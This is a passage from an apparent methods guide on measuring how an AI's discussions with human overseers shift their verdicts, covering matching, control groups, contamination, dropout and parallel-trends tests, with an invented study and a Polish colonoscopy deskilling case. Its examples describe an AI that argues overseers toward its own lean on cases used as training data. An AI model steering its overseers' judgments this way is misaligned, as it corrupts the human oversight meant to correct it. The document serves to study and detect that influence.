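Zeldow and Hatfield show that a stable feature such as topic biases a difference-in-differences only if it is more common on one list and its effect on verdicts changes between the dates. For example, if most of the discussed cases are medical and a scandal makes overseers stricter about medical answers halfway through, the estimate is wrong. Matching on topic fixes this, as does adding topic to a regression that lets its effect differ between dates. The regression in the previous section does so because its outcome is the change in a verdict.

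Matching on the first verdict is riskier. Daw and Hatfield (2018) simulated a treatment with no effect, so any effect an analysis found was an error. When the treated and comparison groups differed in starting level but not in trend, plain difference-in-differences was unbiased, but matching on starting levels introduced bias. This bias was larger when the starting levels were further apart and when successive measurements of the same unit were less correlated. When the groups differed only in trend, the unmatched analysis was already biased, and matching did not make the bias worse.

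The same thing can happen with overseers' scores. Suppose overseers score answers from 0 to 100, and the AI always argues for a higher score but its arguments have no effect. The discussed cases average 60 on both dates and the undiscussed cases average 40, so plain difference-in-differences correctly gives zero. To remove the 20-point gap, a researcher keeps only the cases from each list that first scored about 50. These scores are low for the discussed list, and some are low because the overseer was in a harsh mood. They are high for the undiscussed list, and some are high by chance. If half of each deviation from the list's average was chance, the discussed cases will average 55 on the second date and the undiscussed cases 45. The discussed cases have risen 5 points and the undiscussed cases have fallen 5, which looks like a 10-point effect.

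Matching on the first verdict can also help, and the health-services researcher Melissa Garrido explains the conditions on the blog The Incidental Economist. An editorial published with Daw and Hatfield's paper cited results in which matching on starting levels reduced bias. Daw and Hatfield then ran further simulations and found that the effect of matching depends on how units came to receive the treatment. Matching may help if both groups come from one population and units were treated because their first measurement was low, but it may do harm if the groups come from different populations.

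Matching on first verdicts helps when the AI raises some of its disagreements with overseers and leaves others alone. The right comparison is then undiscussed cases that also began in disagreement, because chance flips raise agreement from 0% to 20% in both lists. Matching is also safe in the randomised design, since chance flips affect both members of a pair equally on average. Matching is harmful when the discussed cases come from the medical desk and the undiscussed cases come from the coding desk.

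### When matching still reduces bias

Real lists may differ in both level and trend, and then neither approach is free of bias. Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, work out which bias is smaller, assuming that outcomes depend linearly on the features of each unit, including one feature that nobody recorded. In the simplest version of their model, let $G_0$ be the gap between the two lists' average scores on the first date, and let $G_1$ be the gap there would have been on the second date without the AI. Let $r$ be the reliability of the first scores, which is the share of their variation within a list that reflects lasting differences between cases and not chance. The biases are

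$$\text{without matching: } G_1 - G_0 \qquad \text{matching on first scores: } G_1(1 - r)$$

and matching does at least as well when

$$r \geq 1 - \left|1 - \frac{G_0}{G_1}\right|.$$

If the gap would have stayed at 20 points without the AI, the ratio is 1, and the matched estimate could be as accurate as the unmatched one only with perfectly reliable scores. If the gap would instead have widened from 20 to 25 points, the unmatched estimate is wrong by 5 points. With a reliability of 0.5, the matched estimate is wrong by 12.5 points, and it becomes as accurate as the unmatched one only when reliability reaches 0.8.

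Judging each case several times before exposure raises reliability. Ham and Miratrix calculate that if one measurement has a reliability of 0.5, matching on two gives 0.67 and on three gives 0.75. In the example, an overseer would have to score every case four times for matching just to do as well as not matching. This assumes independent errors, which is optimistic because overseers can remember their earlier scores.

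With yes-or-no verdicts, 50% agreement and a flip rate of 20%, the reliability of a single verdict is about 0.6. The model is only a rough guide to such data, but it implies that matching on first verdicts helps only if, without any AI, the gap between the lists would have grown by at least two thirds, or shrunk by nearly 30%. Most studies with a few weeks between verdicts probably won't see changes that large.

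Ham and Miratrix give simpler advice about stable features, which is to always match on them, except mainly where two biases offset each other and matching removes only one. They illustrate this with a study of Missouri schools, which found that losing a principal lowered maths results by about 0.035. Matching on seven school characteristics removed an estimated 0.012 of bias, a third of the size of the effect. Matching on six years of earlier results as well removed only another 0.0027. Those earlier results had a reliability of 0.937, just above the 0.936 threshold for recommending matching on them, and the recommendation held in just 53% of resampled datasets. A school's average results over six years are far more reliable than one overseer's verdict.

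Matching can also reduce precision, because researchers discard unmatched cases. Ge and Ham (2025), in *Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Matching Prior to Difference-in-Differences*, extend the same kind of model to cover this and find that matching on stable features does not always beat using all the data. Once researchers have matched on those features, also matching on earlier outcomes makes the estimate more precise. That is a poor reason to do it if the extra matching also increases bias, so Ge and Ham suggest comparing designs by mean squared error, which accounts for both bias and variance.

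Checking whether the matched lists moved in parallel before exposure is not enough to decide which estimate to believe. *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019) found that this check does not reliably distinguish successful from unsuccessful matching, and recommends reporting matched and unmatched results together.

*Choosing A Headline Estimand from Matching, DID, and Hybrid Designs* (Park and Sasaki, 2026) recommends a hybrid design for the headline figure, with the matching and plain difference-in-differences estimates as bounds. The hybrid matches cases on an earlier outcome and then measures the change from a later one, as in the remedy with two verdicts before exposure. Its estimate falls between the other two if, without treatment, the treated units would have had lower outcomes than the others, and if outcomes do not follow an explosive path over time. Because it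 falls between them, it limits the worst error a researcher could make by choosing the wrong design. The first condition is plausible when an AI mostly raises cases where overseers disagree with it. With only one verdict before exposure, though, the hybrid becomes ordinary matching.

### How similar the undiscussed cases should be

The closest match for a discussed case is a near-duplicate, such as the same answer about a different painkiller. News, practice and fatigue should affect verdicts on both about equally. But the AI's arguments will probably carry over to the near-duplicate too. An overseer whom the AI has made more lenient about ibuprofen is unlikely to stay strict about naproxen. The generalized effect on near-duplicates could therefore be almost as large as the total effect, and the concentrated effect could be small.

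Cases about a distant topic avoid most of this spillover but are worse comparisons. For example, a new manager might tell only the exposed team to be lenient about medical answers, which controls can't correct for. If the discussed cases are medical and the undiscussed cases are code, the estimate of the concentrated effect will include the effect of that instruction.

So the concentrated effect depends on which cases researchers leave undiscussed. The middle row below shows the invented study's result, and the other two rows are guesses at what it might have found with different undiscussed cases.

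| Undiscussed cases | Generalized effect | Concentrated effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | 10 points | 2 points | 12 points |
| Same topic, different issue | 4 points | 8 points | 12 points |
| Different topic | 1 point | 11 points | 12 points |

The total effect is the same throughout because it comes only from the discussed list. A researcher who used only near-duplicates might conclude that discussing a case barely matters, while one who used only distant cases might conclude that the AI's influence hardly spreads.

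It is better to include undiscussed cases at two or three distances from the discussed ones and report each result separately. A bank of 40 cases could cover ten topics, with two pairs of near-duplicates in each. Researchers pick two topics at random that the AI will not discuss. In each of the other eight, they pick one pair at random and then one case from that pair for the AI to discuss. This gives 8 discussed cases, 8 near-duplicates of them, 16 other cases on the same topics and 8 cases on the undiscussed topics. Because the undiscussed topics are chosen at random, their cases are comparable to the others on average, though with only two such topics it is worth making a new draw for each overseer. The estimates will be noisier because the AI discusses 8 cases instead of 20.

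Researchers should define the distance between cases by the reasons that bear on their verdicts, not by their wording. Answers about a drug and a power tool share few words, but the verdicts on both may depend on whether a rare danger needs a warning. For each pair of cases, pilot overseers could rate how far a good reason to change one verdict would also be a reason to change the other.

### How many cases to discuss

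The share of cases the AI discusses can also alter the effects. Raji and Liu, whose models of judges' attention appeared in the previous section, tested this by simulation on the Dane County data (1,891 cases over 274 days). They divided the real judge's cases among imaginary judges without changing which cases came with a recommendation. With two judges, they compared giving each judge recommendations on half their cases with giving one judge recommendations on every case and the other none. With three judges, they compared an equal split of the recommendations with a 60%, 30% and 10% split, in which the first judge saw one on about 90% of their cases. The estimated effect changed more in the two-judge comparison than in the three-judge one.

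For two judges who respond more as they see more recommendations, Raji and Liu prove that the estimates from the two designs differ by

$$\frac{a\rho}{2},$$

where $a$ is how much the chance of following a conflicting recommendation rises between seeing none and seeing one on every case, and $\rho$ is the average difference between the recommended decision and the judge's own. In the earlier detention example, $a$ is 0.4 and $\rho$ is 0.3, which gives the 6-point gap.

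The simulations assume that seeing recommendations on some cases doesn't change how judges decide the others, so they can't reveal a generalized effect. The trial data weakly suggest one. On days when the judge saw recommendations on a larger share of cases, decisions on the other cases matched the hidden recommendations a little less often (a correlation of −0.18), while decisions on cases with a visible recommendation matched it more often (a correlation of 0.26). The judge handled only about seven cases a day, so these daily rates are noisy, and Raji and Liu call the evidence far from conclusive. If the pattern is real, the generalized effect in that courtroom was negative and grew stronger as the share of cases with visible recommendations rose.

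A study of overseers can test this directly by randomly assigning some exposed overseers to discuss 20 of the 40 cases and others to discuss 4. The second group's results would also test the earlier estimate that discussing a tenth of an overseer's cases raises overall agreement by 4.8 points.

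## Choosing control overseers and keeping them unexposed

In the invented study, control overseers' agreement with the AI's lean rose by 2 percentage points on the discussed list, perhaps because of news, practice or a new company policy. Being asked the same questions twice may also have contributed, since that can change people's answers. An overseer who hesitated over a case on the first date might look it up that evening, or might remember the first verdict and repeat it to be consistent.

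Controls need the same instructions, pay and deadlines as the exposed overseers for the subtraction to remove all of this. If the controls give their second verdicts a week after the exposed overseers, and a drug recall makes the news during that week, the estimate will include the effect of the recall.

### Why chance should decide who meets the AI

Many offices already have some people who use AI all day and others who refuse to use it. The second group may make poor controls, because their verdicts may change differently over time for reasons other than exposure, and the comparison cancels out only lasting differences between the groups. Suppose the AI leans toward "acceptable" on most cases, and a newspaper reports that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. Agreement with the lean might then fall by 3 points among the controls, who already distrust AI. If agreement among the exposed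 overseers rises by 14 points, 2 of which would have occurred without the AI, the estimate would be $14 - (-3) = 17$ points instead of 12.

Enthusiasts may also respond more strongly to the AI itself. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports two experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. Participants said whether they would prefer a human or an AI adviser, then played an investment game with real incentives. Those who strongly preferred one kind of adviser followed that kind's advice more. A study that exposes only volunteers might therefore find a larger effect than a company would see if it gave the same AI to everyone.

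People's stated views of AI don't reliably predict how much it influences them, though. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often, yet most chose the professional when they could pick their adviser. AI may still easily persuade an overseer who claims to dislike it.

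Random assignment avoids this guesswork. Researchers can collect the first verdicts, pair overseers with similar experience and similar agreement with the lean, and randomly choose one member of each pair to use the AI. The groups can still differ by chance, which matters a good deal with only a few dozen overseers. Promising the controls access to the AI after their second verdicts also helps, because it gives them less reason to seek it out earlier.

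### The Polish endoscopists

A study of doctors shows how hard a result is to interpret without controls. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that can mark suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. They did so as part of a randomised trial, which switched the software on for some dates and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change.

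The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a cancer or at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the drop.

The fall looks like a generalized effect, because colonoscopies without AI correspond to undiscussed cases, but it is only a before-and-after change. All four centres had introduced the AI, so Budzyń and colleagues had no unexposed centre whose change they could subtract. The fall is therefore like the exposed overseers' 5-point rise on the undiscussed list before the controls' 1-point change is subtracted.

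The missing comparison also makes it hard to tell whether the software helped overall. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI. That was 2.9 points higher than without AI, but 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived. If AI exposure caused the whole 6-point fall in unassisted detection, introducing the software may have made detection worse overall. If something else caused the fall, the software may have helped. The study's adjusted comparison of AI-assisted colonoscopies with those before AI was not statistically significant, so it does not establish whether the software helped or harmed detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit because doctors in the "no AI" group had been using AI on other patients.

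Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested other explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors tired or rushed. He added that new technology often brings organisational changes, which the study did not measure. He also doubted that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. A change in habits would still be an effect of AI exposure.

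The workload explanation is weaker than it first appears, because the count includes only diagnostic colonoscopies. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more diagnostic patients from the waiting list, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the count did. The change in patients seems more concerning. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and a critic told Michigan Public (2025) that age differences might explain the result. The age adjustment distinguished only between patients under 60 and those 60 or over. However, the later group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas.

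Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also suspects that differences between the patients remained after adjustment, and points out that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Shorter inspections could be a rival explanation if a busier schedule caused them, but they could be part of the AI's effect if doctors spent less time because they had come to rely on the software. Budzyń and colleagues raise regression to the mean, since the centre that started highest, at 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points, while the one that started lowest, at 21.7%, fell by less than 1 point. Regression to the mean could account for the uneven falls, but it would account for the overall fall only if the four centres' combined results had been unusually good for a few months.

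Controls could have dealt with much of this. The screening suspension was national, so Polish centres without AI went through it too. If detection had fallen by 4 points at those centres, the estimated effect of AI would have been $-6 - (-4) = -2$ points. Better still, each centre could have randomly assigned some of its endoscopists to work only on dates without AI, which would also have removed the effect of local changes such as a new schedule.

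The journal printed several letters about the study. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that once a tool does a task reliably, doctors may practise it less and put their attention elsewhere, which need not be harmful. In a reply printed alongside the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions. They called for trials that attend carefully to control conditions and time effects, but did not return to the workload explanation.

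Two other studies found no such decline, though apparently neither followed doctors who never used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period with AI. The endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of colonoscopies before that period and 30.0% after it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other dates. However, the less experienced Norwegians were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

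*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, studied a Yokohama hospital that had installed AI in half its endoscopy units. Detection without AI did not decline over three years, but the study compared procedures with and without AI, so it has the same gap. A narrative review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss after AI exposure only in the Polish study, and listed time trends, changes in the mix of patients and season as possible explanations for that result.

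### When controls use AI anyway

Keeping a control group away from AI is getting harder. Gallup's surveys show that a growing share of US employees use AI at work, and people who judge AI outputs for a living may well use it more than most.

Some control overseers will use AI on the task itself. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that around 30% of online workers used a language model to write summaries when nobody had told them whether they could. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. Overseers have less to gain from cheating, since recording a verdict takes less typing than writing a summary, but chatbots have become much more common since 2023.

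Suppose 30% of the controls in the invented study get the same exposure as the exposed overseers. Their agreement on the discussed list rises by an extra 12 points, so the average rise among all controls is $2 + 0.3 \times 12 = 5.6$ points instead of 2. The estimate of the total effect becomes

$$14 - 5.6 = 8.4 = 12 \times 0.7.$$

The concentrated effect shrinks in the same proportion, from 8 points to 5.6, as does the generalized effect, from 4 to 2.8. If 15% of the controls were contaminated, the estimated total effect would be 10.2 points.

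Researchers can correct for the dilution if they know what share of each group met the AI. They divide the estimate by the exposed group's share minus the control group's share, here $8.4 / (1 - 0.3) = 12$ points. Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate. It applies only to overseers whose exposure depended on the coin toss, which excludes people who would have found an AI either way. The correction is also wrong if the shares are wrong. If researchers record only 10% of controls as using AI when 30% did, the corrected figure is only about 9.3 points. The division also magnifies the noise along with the effect, so a study with this much contamination needs about twice as many overseers to be as informative as one with none.

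Some kinds of AI use dilute the estimates more than others. If 30% of controls never mention the cases to an AI, but talk with one about drug warnings in general and pick up the same 4-point generalized effect, their agreement rises equally on both lists. The total effect then appears as 10.8 points and the generalized effect as 2.8, but the concentrated effect is still 8 because the triple difference subtracts the shared rise. Controls may also use a different chatbot that argues against the study AI's lean, which moves them the other way and can make the estimate too large.

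Researchers should log AI use in both groups. The exposed overseers can hold their conversations in a program that saves every transcript, and company computers can record visits to AI services by anyone in the study. These logs miss AI use on phones and the AI-written answers that search engines show to people who only wanted to look up a dose. A short questionnaire after the second verdicts can catch some of this exposure, provided nobody loses pay for an honest answer.

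Controls who admit to using AI should stay in the analysis. They may have turned to it because they already had doubts, so dropping them would make the control group's verdicts look more stable than they are. The main analysis should compare all overseers by their original random assignment and use the logs only to correct for controls' AI use.

### Contact between the groups

A control can also hear the AI's arguments from an exposed colleague. This dilutes the estimate in much the same way, but computer logs won't record it. Wang and Baiocchi assume in their framework that a person's decisions may depend on their own earlier assistance but not on anyone else's. That is reasonable for raters who work from home and have never met, but doubtful for a team that meets every week to settle disagreements about the kind of case in the study.

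Assigning whole teams to one group or the other reduces contact between exposed and control overseers, but the study may have only a handful of teams, and a new manager in one of them can distort the result. As a compromise, researchers can randomise individuals in most teams and leave a few randomly chosen teams with no AI. If controls who work beside exposed overseers move further toward the lean than controls in the teams without AI, colleagues are probably passing on the arguments. Researchers can also ask everyone not to discuss the cases until the study ends, and postpone any team meetings about them.

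### Unequal dropout

Conversations with an AI take time, and some exposed overseers will quit before the second verdicts. Those who quit may be the ones who found the AI irritating or unconvincing. Suppose a fifth of the exposed group quits, and their agreement would have risen by only 2 points, as it did among the controls. If the whole group's average rise would have been 14 points, the overseers who stayed must have risen by 17, since $0.8 \times 17 + 0.2 \times 2 = 14$. Measuring only those who stayed would then give a total effect of $17 - 2 = 15$ points instead of $14 - 2 = 12$.

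Losing the same share of controls as exposed overseers does not solve the problem if the controls leave for different reasons, such as boredom. It is worth comparing the first verdicts of people who left and people who stayed, but even if these match, the two groups' verdicts might have changed by different amounts had everyone stayed.

A change in who contributes data can look like a change in skill, as it did in Pedersen and colleagues' study. Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, the raw detection rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% after it. Three of the seven started with below-average rates, and they performed 44% of the group's colonoscopies in the first phase but only 12% in the last. Among the other four, the rate rose only from 37.5% to 38.8%. Most of the apparent gain came from the weaker detectors doing fewer procedures. Using a statistical model that allows for differences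 between endoscopists, Pedersen and colleagues found practically no change. A study of overseers should likewise compare each person's later verdicts only with that person's own earlier ones.

The best remedy is to collect second verdicts from people who have stopped talking with the AI, and to pay for those verdicts separately from the conversations. If the verdicts are still missing, researchers can calculate the smallest and largest effects possible. In the example, one in five exposed overseers dropped out, and those who stayed finish at 67% agreement. The whole exposed group would finish at 53.6% if every missing verdict disagreed with the lean, and at 73.6% if every one agreed. With both subgroups starting at 50% and no dropout among controls, the total effect lies between 1.6 and 21.6 points, which is a very wide range.

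### What the comparison group does instead

If the controls do nothing between the two dates, the 12 points could have several explanations. Exposed overseers spent longer on the discussed cases, read new facts and arguments, and discussed the cases with someone who took a side. Any of these might change a verdict even if no AI were involved. Researchers can separate these explanations by adding groups that spend the same amount of time on the discussed list but do something else with it. Only the first row of the table comes from the invented study, and the other rows are guesses at what extra groups might show.

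| Activity between the two dates | Rise in agreement | Further rise with the AI | Explanations the comparison removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 2 points | 12 points | News, policy changes, practice, being asked twice |
| Rereading the cases | 4 points | 10 points | Also extra time and attention |
| Reading a written brief | 9 points | 5 points | Also the facts and arguments |
| Discussion with a human | 11 points | 3 points | Also talking it through with someone who takes a side |

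Having controls reread the case takes little effort, and it also accounts for the possibility that being told to look again suggests the first verdict was wrong. The brief needs to contain the arguments the AI makes in conversation, so its readers are not really unexposed, even if a person typed it, and they cannot replace the ordinary controls. The human has to argue from the same brief, for the verdict the AI leans toward, and for as long as the AI would. Otherwise, comparing the human with the AI mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of better or worse arguments.

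A control group that discusses cases with humans shows only whether discussion with an AI changes verdicts more than discussion with a human does. In Musso's investment experiments, participants moved an average of 43% of the way toward the advice they received, as when someone who first invests £100 hears a recommendation of £200 and settles on £143. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference overall, although participants slightly preferred human advisers. If overseers behave the same way, both kinds of discussion could raise agreement by, say, 12 points more than no discussion. The difference between them would then be zero, and a company that reported only that difference might wrongly conclude that its AI had not affected the verdicts.

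AI and human advice do not always have equal effects. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people toward the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively. The result may differ from Musso's because of the format. Musso's participants received a recommendation between two investment decisions, while a chatbot can answer objections. Overseers who discuss cases with an AI are probably closer to the chatbot users, so the human comparison could well show a difference.

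For a company deciding whether to trust verdicts as training data, the comparison with overseers who had no discussion matters most, because the verdicts have shifted by 12 points whatever the mechanism. The other control groups help the company decide what to change. If reading a brief produces nearly all of the shift, switching to a less persuasive chatbot that presents the same arguments will not help much. But splitting only a few dozen overseers five ways would leave every group too small to show much, so it is probably best to keep the ordinary controls and add at most one other group.

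## The parallel-trends assumption and how to test it

The invented study's estimates all rely on the control overseers' verdicts to indicate what the exposed overseers would have decided without the AI. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because the exposed overseers did meet the AI. But researchers can look for signs that it fails and calculate how much a failure would change the result.

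Let $\Delta Y(0,0)$ be the change in agreement with the AI's lean that would occur between the two dates if the overseer never met the AI. For the total effect, the parallel trends assumption is

$$E[\Delta Y(0,0) \mid \text{exposed, discussed list}] = E[\Delta Y(0,0) \mid \text{control, discussed list}].$$

The parallel-trends assumption is that, without AI exposure, the exposed overseers would have changed by the same 2 points as the control overseers. We can't observe that counterfactual change. Estimating the generalized effect requires the same assumption for the undiscussed list, where the controls changed by 1 point.

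Both equations also require that the AI has not yet affected overseers when they give their first verdicts. If overseers hear that they will soon discuss their cases with an AI, they may think harder about those cases or guess what it will argue, which would put part of the effect in the baseline. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the first verdicts before revealing which overseers will talk to the AI.

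### Why the triple difference needs only one assumption

For the concentrated effect, the assumption is that without exposure, the gap between discussed and undiscussed cases would have changed equally in both groups of overseers:

$$E[\Delta Y(0,0) \mid \text{exposed, discussed}] - E[\Delta Y(0,0) \mid \text{exposed, undiscussed}]$$
$$= E[\Delta Y(0,0) \mid \text{control, discussed}] - E[\Delta Y(0,0) \mid \text{control, undiscussed}].$$

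Since the triple difference is one difference-in-differences minus another, it might seem to need parallel trends on both lists. Olden and Møen (2022), in *The Triple Difference Estimator*, show that it doesn't. Two biased estimates can have an unbiased difference, as long as the bias is the same in both. If $b_D$ is the bias on the discussed list and $b_U$ the bias on the undiscussed list, then

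$$(\text{total} + b_D) - (\text{generalized} + b_U) = \text{concentrated} + (b_D - b_U).$$

Suppose the exposed team's new manager raised agreement by 3 points on both lists. The true total effect is then 9 points and the true generalized effect is 1, so the estimates of 12 and 4 are both 3 points too high. Their difference, the estimated concentrated effect, is still correct at 8. Now suppose the discussed list is mostly medical and the manager talked mainly about medical answers, raising agreement by 3 points on that list but only 1 point on the other. The true concentrated effect is then 6, so the estimate of 8 is 2 points too high.

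The triple difference can therefore remain valid despite problems that would bias either simple comparison, but it estimates only the concentrated effect. To estimate the AI's total effect, a company still needs parallel trends on the discussed list.

### Errors with covariates and staggered starts

Sometimes the assumption is plausible only among overseers who are alike in some recorded characteristic, or covariate, such as experience. Suppose that without any AI, in both the exposed and control groups, novices' agreement would rise by 6 points more on the discussed list than on the undiscussed one, while veterans' agreement would rise equally on both. Suppose also that 75% of the exposed overseers are novices, compared with 25% of the controls. The gap between the lists would then grow by 4.5 points in the exposed group and 1.5 points in the control group without any AI, so the triple difference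 would be 3 points too high.

To fix this, the analyst has to reweight the controls to match the exposed group's mix of novices and veterans, with novices counting for 75%. Adjusting for experience within each group and then subtracting the results leaves the whole error in place, because each group's adjusted figure still reflects its own mix.

Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna demonstrate the problem in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (2025), using 1,000 simulated datasets in which the treatment had no effect. Subtracting two separately adjusted estimates gave substantially biased results, and so did adding covariates to the usual regression. Their method compares the treated units with each of the three untreated groups in turn, weighting each comparison to the treated units' characteristics. In a study of overseers, the treated units are the exposed overseers' discussed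 cases.

A different error can arise when teams start using the AI at different times. Analysts often pool everyone who has not started yet into one comparison group, which is acceptable in many two-group designs but can bias a triple difference. Consider two teams that have not yet met the AI:

| Change without AI | Discussed list | Undiscussed list | Gap | Share of cases on discussed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
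| Team starting later | +10 points | +8 points | 2 points | 80% |
| Team never starting | +2 points | 0 points | 2 points | 20% |

Either team alone gives the correct gap of 2 points. If both teams judge the same number of cases, pooling their cases gives a rise of $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 2 = 8.4$ points on the discussed list and $0.2 \times 8 + 0.8 \times 0 = 1.6$ on the undiscussed list. The pooled gap is 6.8 points because most of the discussed cases come from the team whose agreement was rising anyway. In one of Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna's simulations, this kind of pooling gave a negative estimate every time, although the true effect was 10.

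They recommend making a separate estimate with each comparison group and combining the estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones. In their simulation, confidence intervals were about 50% wider when they used only the units that never started. Researchers who control the design can avoid the problem more simply by putting the same share of every team's cases on the discussed list.

### What randomisation makes unnecessary

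If researchers randomly assign which overseers are exposed to the AI, parallel trends holds on average by design, so they don't have to rule out the influence of managers or the news. Randomising only the cases is enough to estimate the concentrated effect, but not the total or generalized effect. Researchers who randomise overseers should still randomise the cases too, so that the generalized effect is the same on both lists on average.

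Randomisation cannot prevent problems that arise after assignment, such as dropout or AI use in the control group, but it changes why researchers check earlier trends. In a randomised study, a large difference between the groups' earlier trends suggests bad luck or a mistake in the assignment. When a company has already given the AI to one team and not another, those trends are among the main evidence that the comparison is fair.

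### Earlier rounds and placebo comparisons

Suppose the invented study had not been randomised, but the overseers had also judged the cases in two earlier rounds. Round 3 below is the "before" round from the earlier tables, and round 4 is the "after" round. The last column is the exposed overseers' gap between the lists minus the controls' gap.

| Round | Exposed, discussed | Exposed, undiscussed | Control, discussed | Control, undiscussed | Difference in gaps |
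|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 49% | 50% | 50% | −1 |
| 2 | 48% | 49% | 50% | 49% | −2 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 (after exposure) | 64% | 55% | 52% | 51% | +8 |

With parallel trends and no noise, the last column would have stayed constant until round 3. It fell by 1 point and then rose by 2 before exposure, and rose by 8 after it. The first two changes are placebo estimates, which are results of the same calculation for periods when the AI cannot have had any effect.

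More rounds before the AI exposure are better. A contributor to the World Bank's Development Impact blog finds ten earlier periods more comforting than a few, mostly because they leave more time for a difference in trends to emerge. But each extra round also makes overseers more likely to remember and repeat their old verdicts. A company whose staff regularly judge a fixed set of calibration cases may already have the data it needs.

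Researchers cannot use earlier rounds to detect a disturbance that begins at the same time as exposure to the AI. If the new manager starts that same week, the trends could look parallel across all three rounds before exposure. A placebo comparison over the study period can help. Researchers can take two teams that were never exposed to the AI, treat one as exposed, and calculate the same triple difference between rounds 3 and 4. A result far from zero would show that teams sometimes diverge by that much without any AI.

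Economists often use people whom a policy cannot affect as a placebo group. The undiscussed cases cannot be used this way, because the AI's effect may generalize to them.

### Why passing a pre-test proves little

Researchers commonly test whether the groups' trends differed significantly before AI exposure and, if they find no significant difference, assume parallel trends. But noisy data can pass this test even when the trends differ a lot.

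Suppose the standard error of each change in the last column is 4 points, about what flips alone would produce with 25 overseers in each group, 20 cases on each list and a flip rate of 20%. A real violation of 4 points, half the estimated effect, would reach significance in a given earlier comparison only about 17% of the time. The violation would have to be about 11 points, larger than the estimated effect, to reach significance 80% of the time.

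Published economics papers have the same weakness. In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth (2022) found 70 papers in three leading journals that plotted earlier trends, and obtained the data needed to examine 12 of them. For each of the 12, Roth calculated how steep a steady difference in trends would have to be for the usual test to detect it 80% of the time. The bias from such a difference was often about as large as the paper's estimated effect, and sometimes larger. If the difference in trends were one the test would detect only half the time, the worst-affected paper's 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect 24% of the time.

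The bias can even be larger in datasets that pass the test. Suppose the difference in gaps is growing by 4 points a round for reasons unrelated to the AI. The test is most likely to miss this trend when the difference in round 3 happens to come out too low, because the rise from round 2 then looks small. But a low round 3 also exaggerates the rise to round 4, which the researcher attributes to the AI. Roth simulated trends that the test would catch half the time. For 9 of the 12 papers, the bias in the first period after treatment was larger among datasets that passed than among all datasets, and for one paper it was roughly twice as large.

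Roth therefore recommends calculating in advance which violations a test could detect, and using knowledge of the setting to decide which are plausible. For overseers, a steady difference in trends might arise because one team is still learning the job. Extra earlier rounds would help detect that, but not a sudden change in instructions.

### Bounding the error

Instead of asking whether the assumption holds exactly, researchers can ask how badly it would have to fail to change their conclusion. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, propose limiting the violation after exposure to some multiple of the largest one seen before. Let $\delta_t$ be the part of the difference in gaps in round $t$ that has nothing to do with the AI, counting the last round before exposure as round 0. For every step after exposure, the limit is

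$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \leq M \times \text{the largest earlier change between consecutive rounds}.$$

The largest earlier change in the table is 2 points. Setting $M = 1$ allows a violation of that size after exposure, so the concentrated effect lies between $8 - 2 = 6$ and $8 + 2 = 10$ points, before allowing for sampling error. Setting $M = 2$ gives a range of 4 to 12. The range reaches zero only at $M = 4$, so the AI could have had no concentrated effect only if the groups drifted apart four times as fast after exposure as they ever did before.

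The limit applies to each step, so violations can accumulate. If overseers judge the cases again a month later and the estimate is still 8 points, $M = 1$ allows 4 points of error, and the range is 4 to 12 points. A study may therefore give stronger evidence that the AI changed verdicts than that the change lasted.

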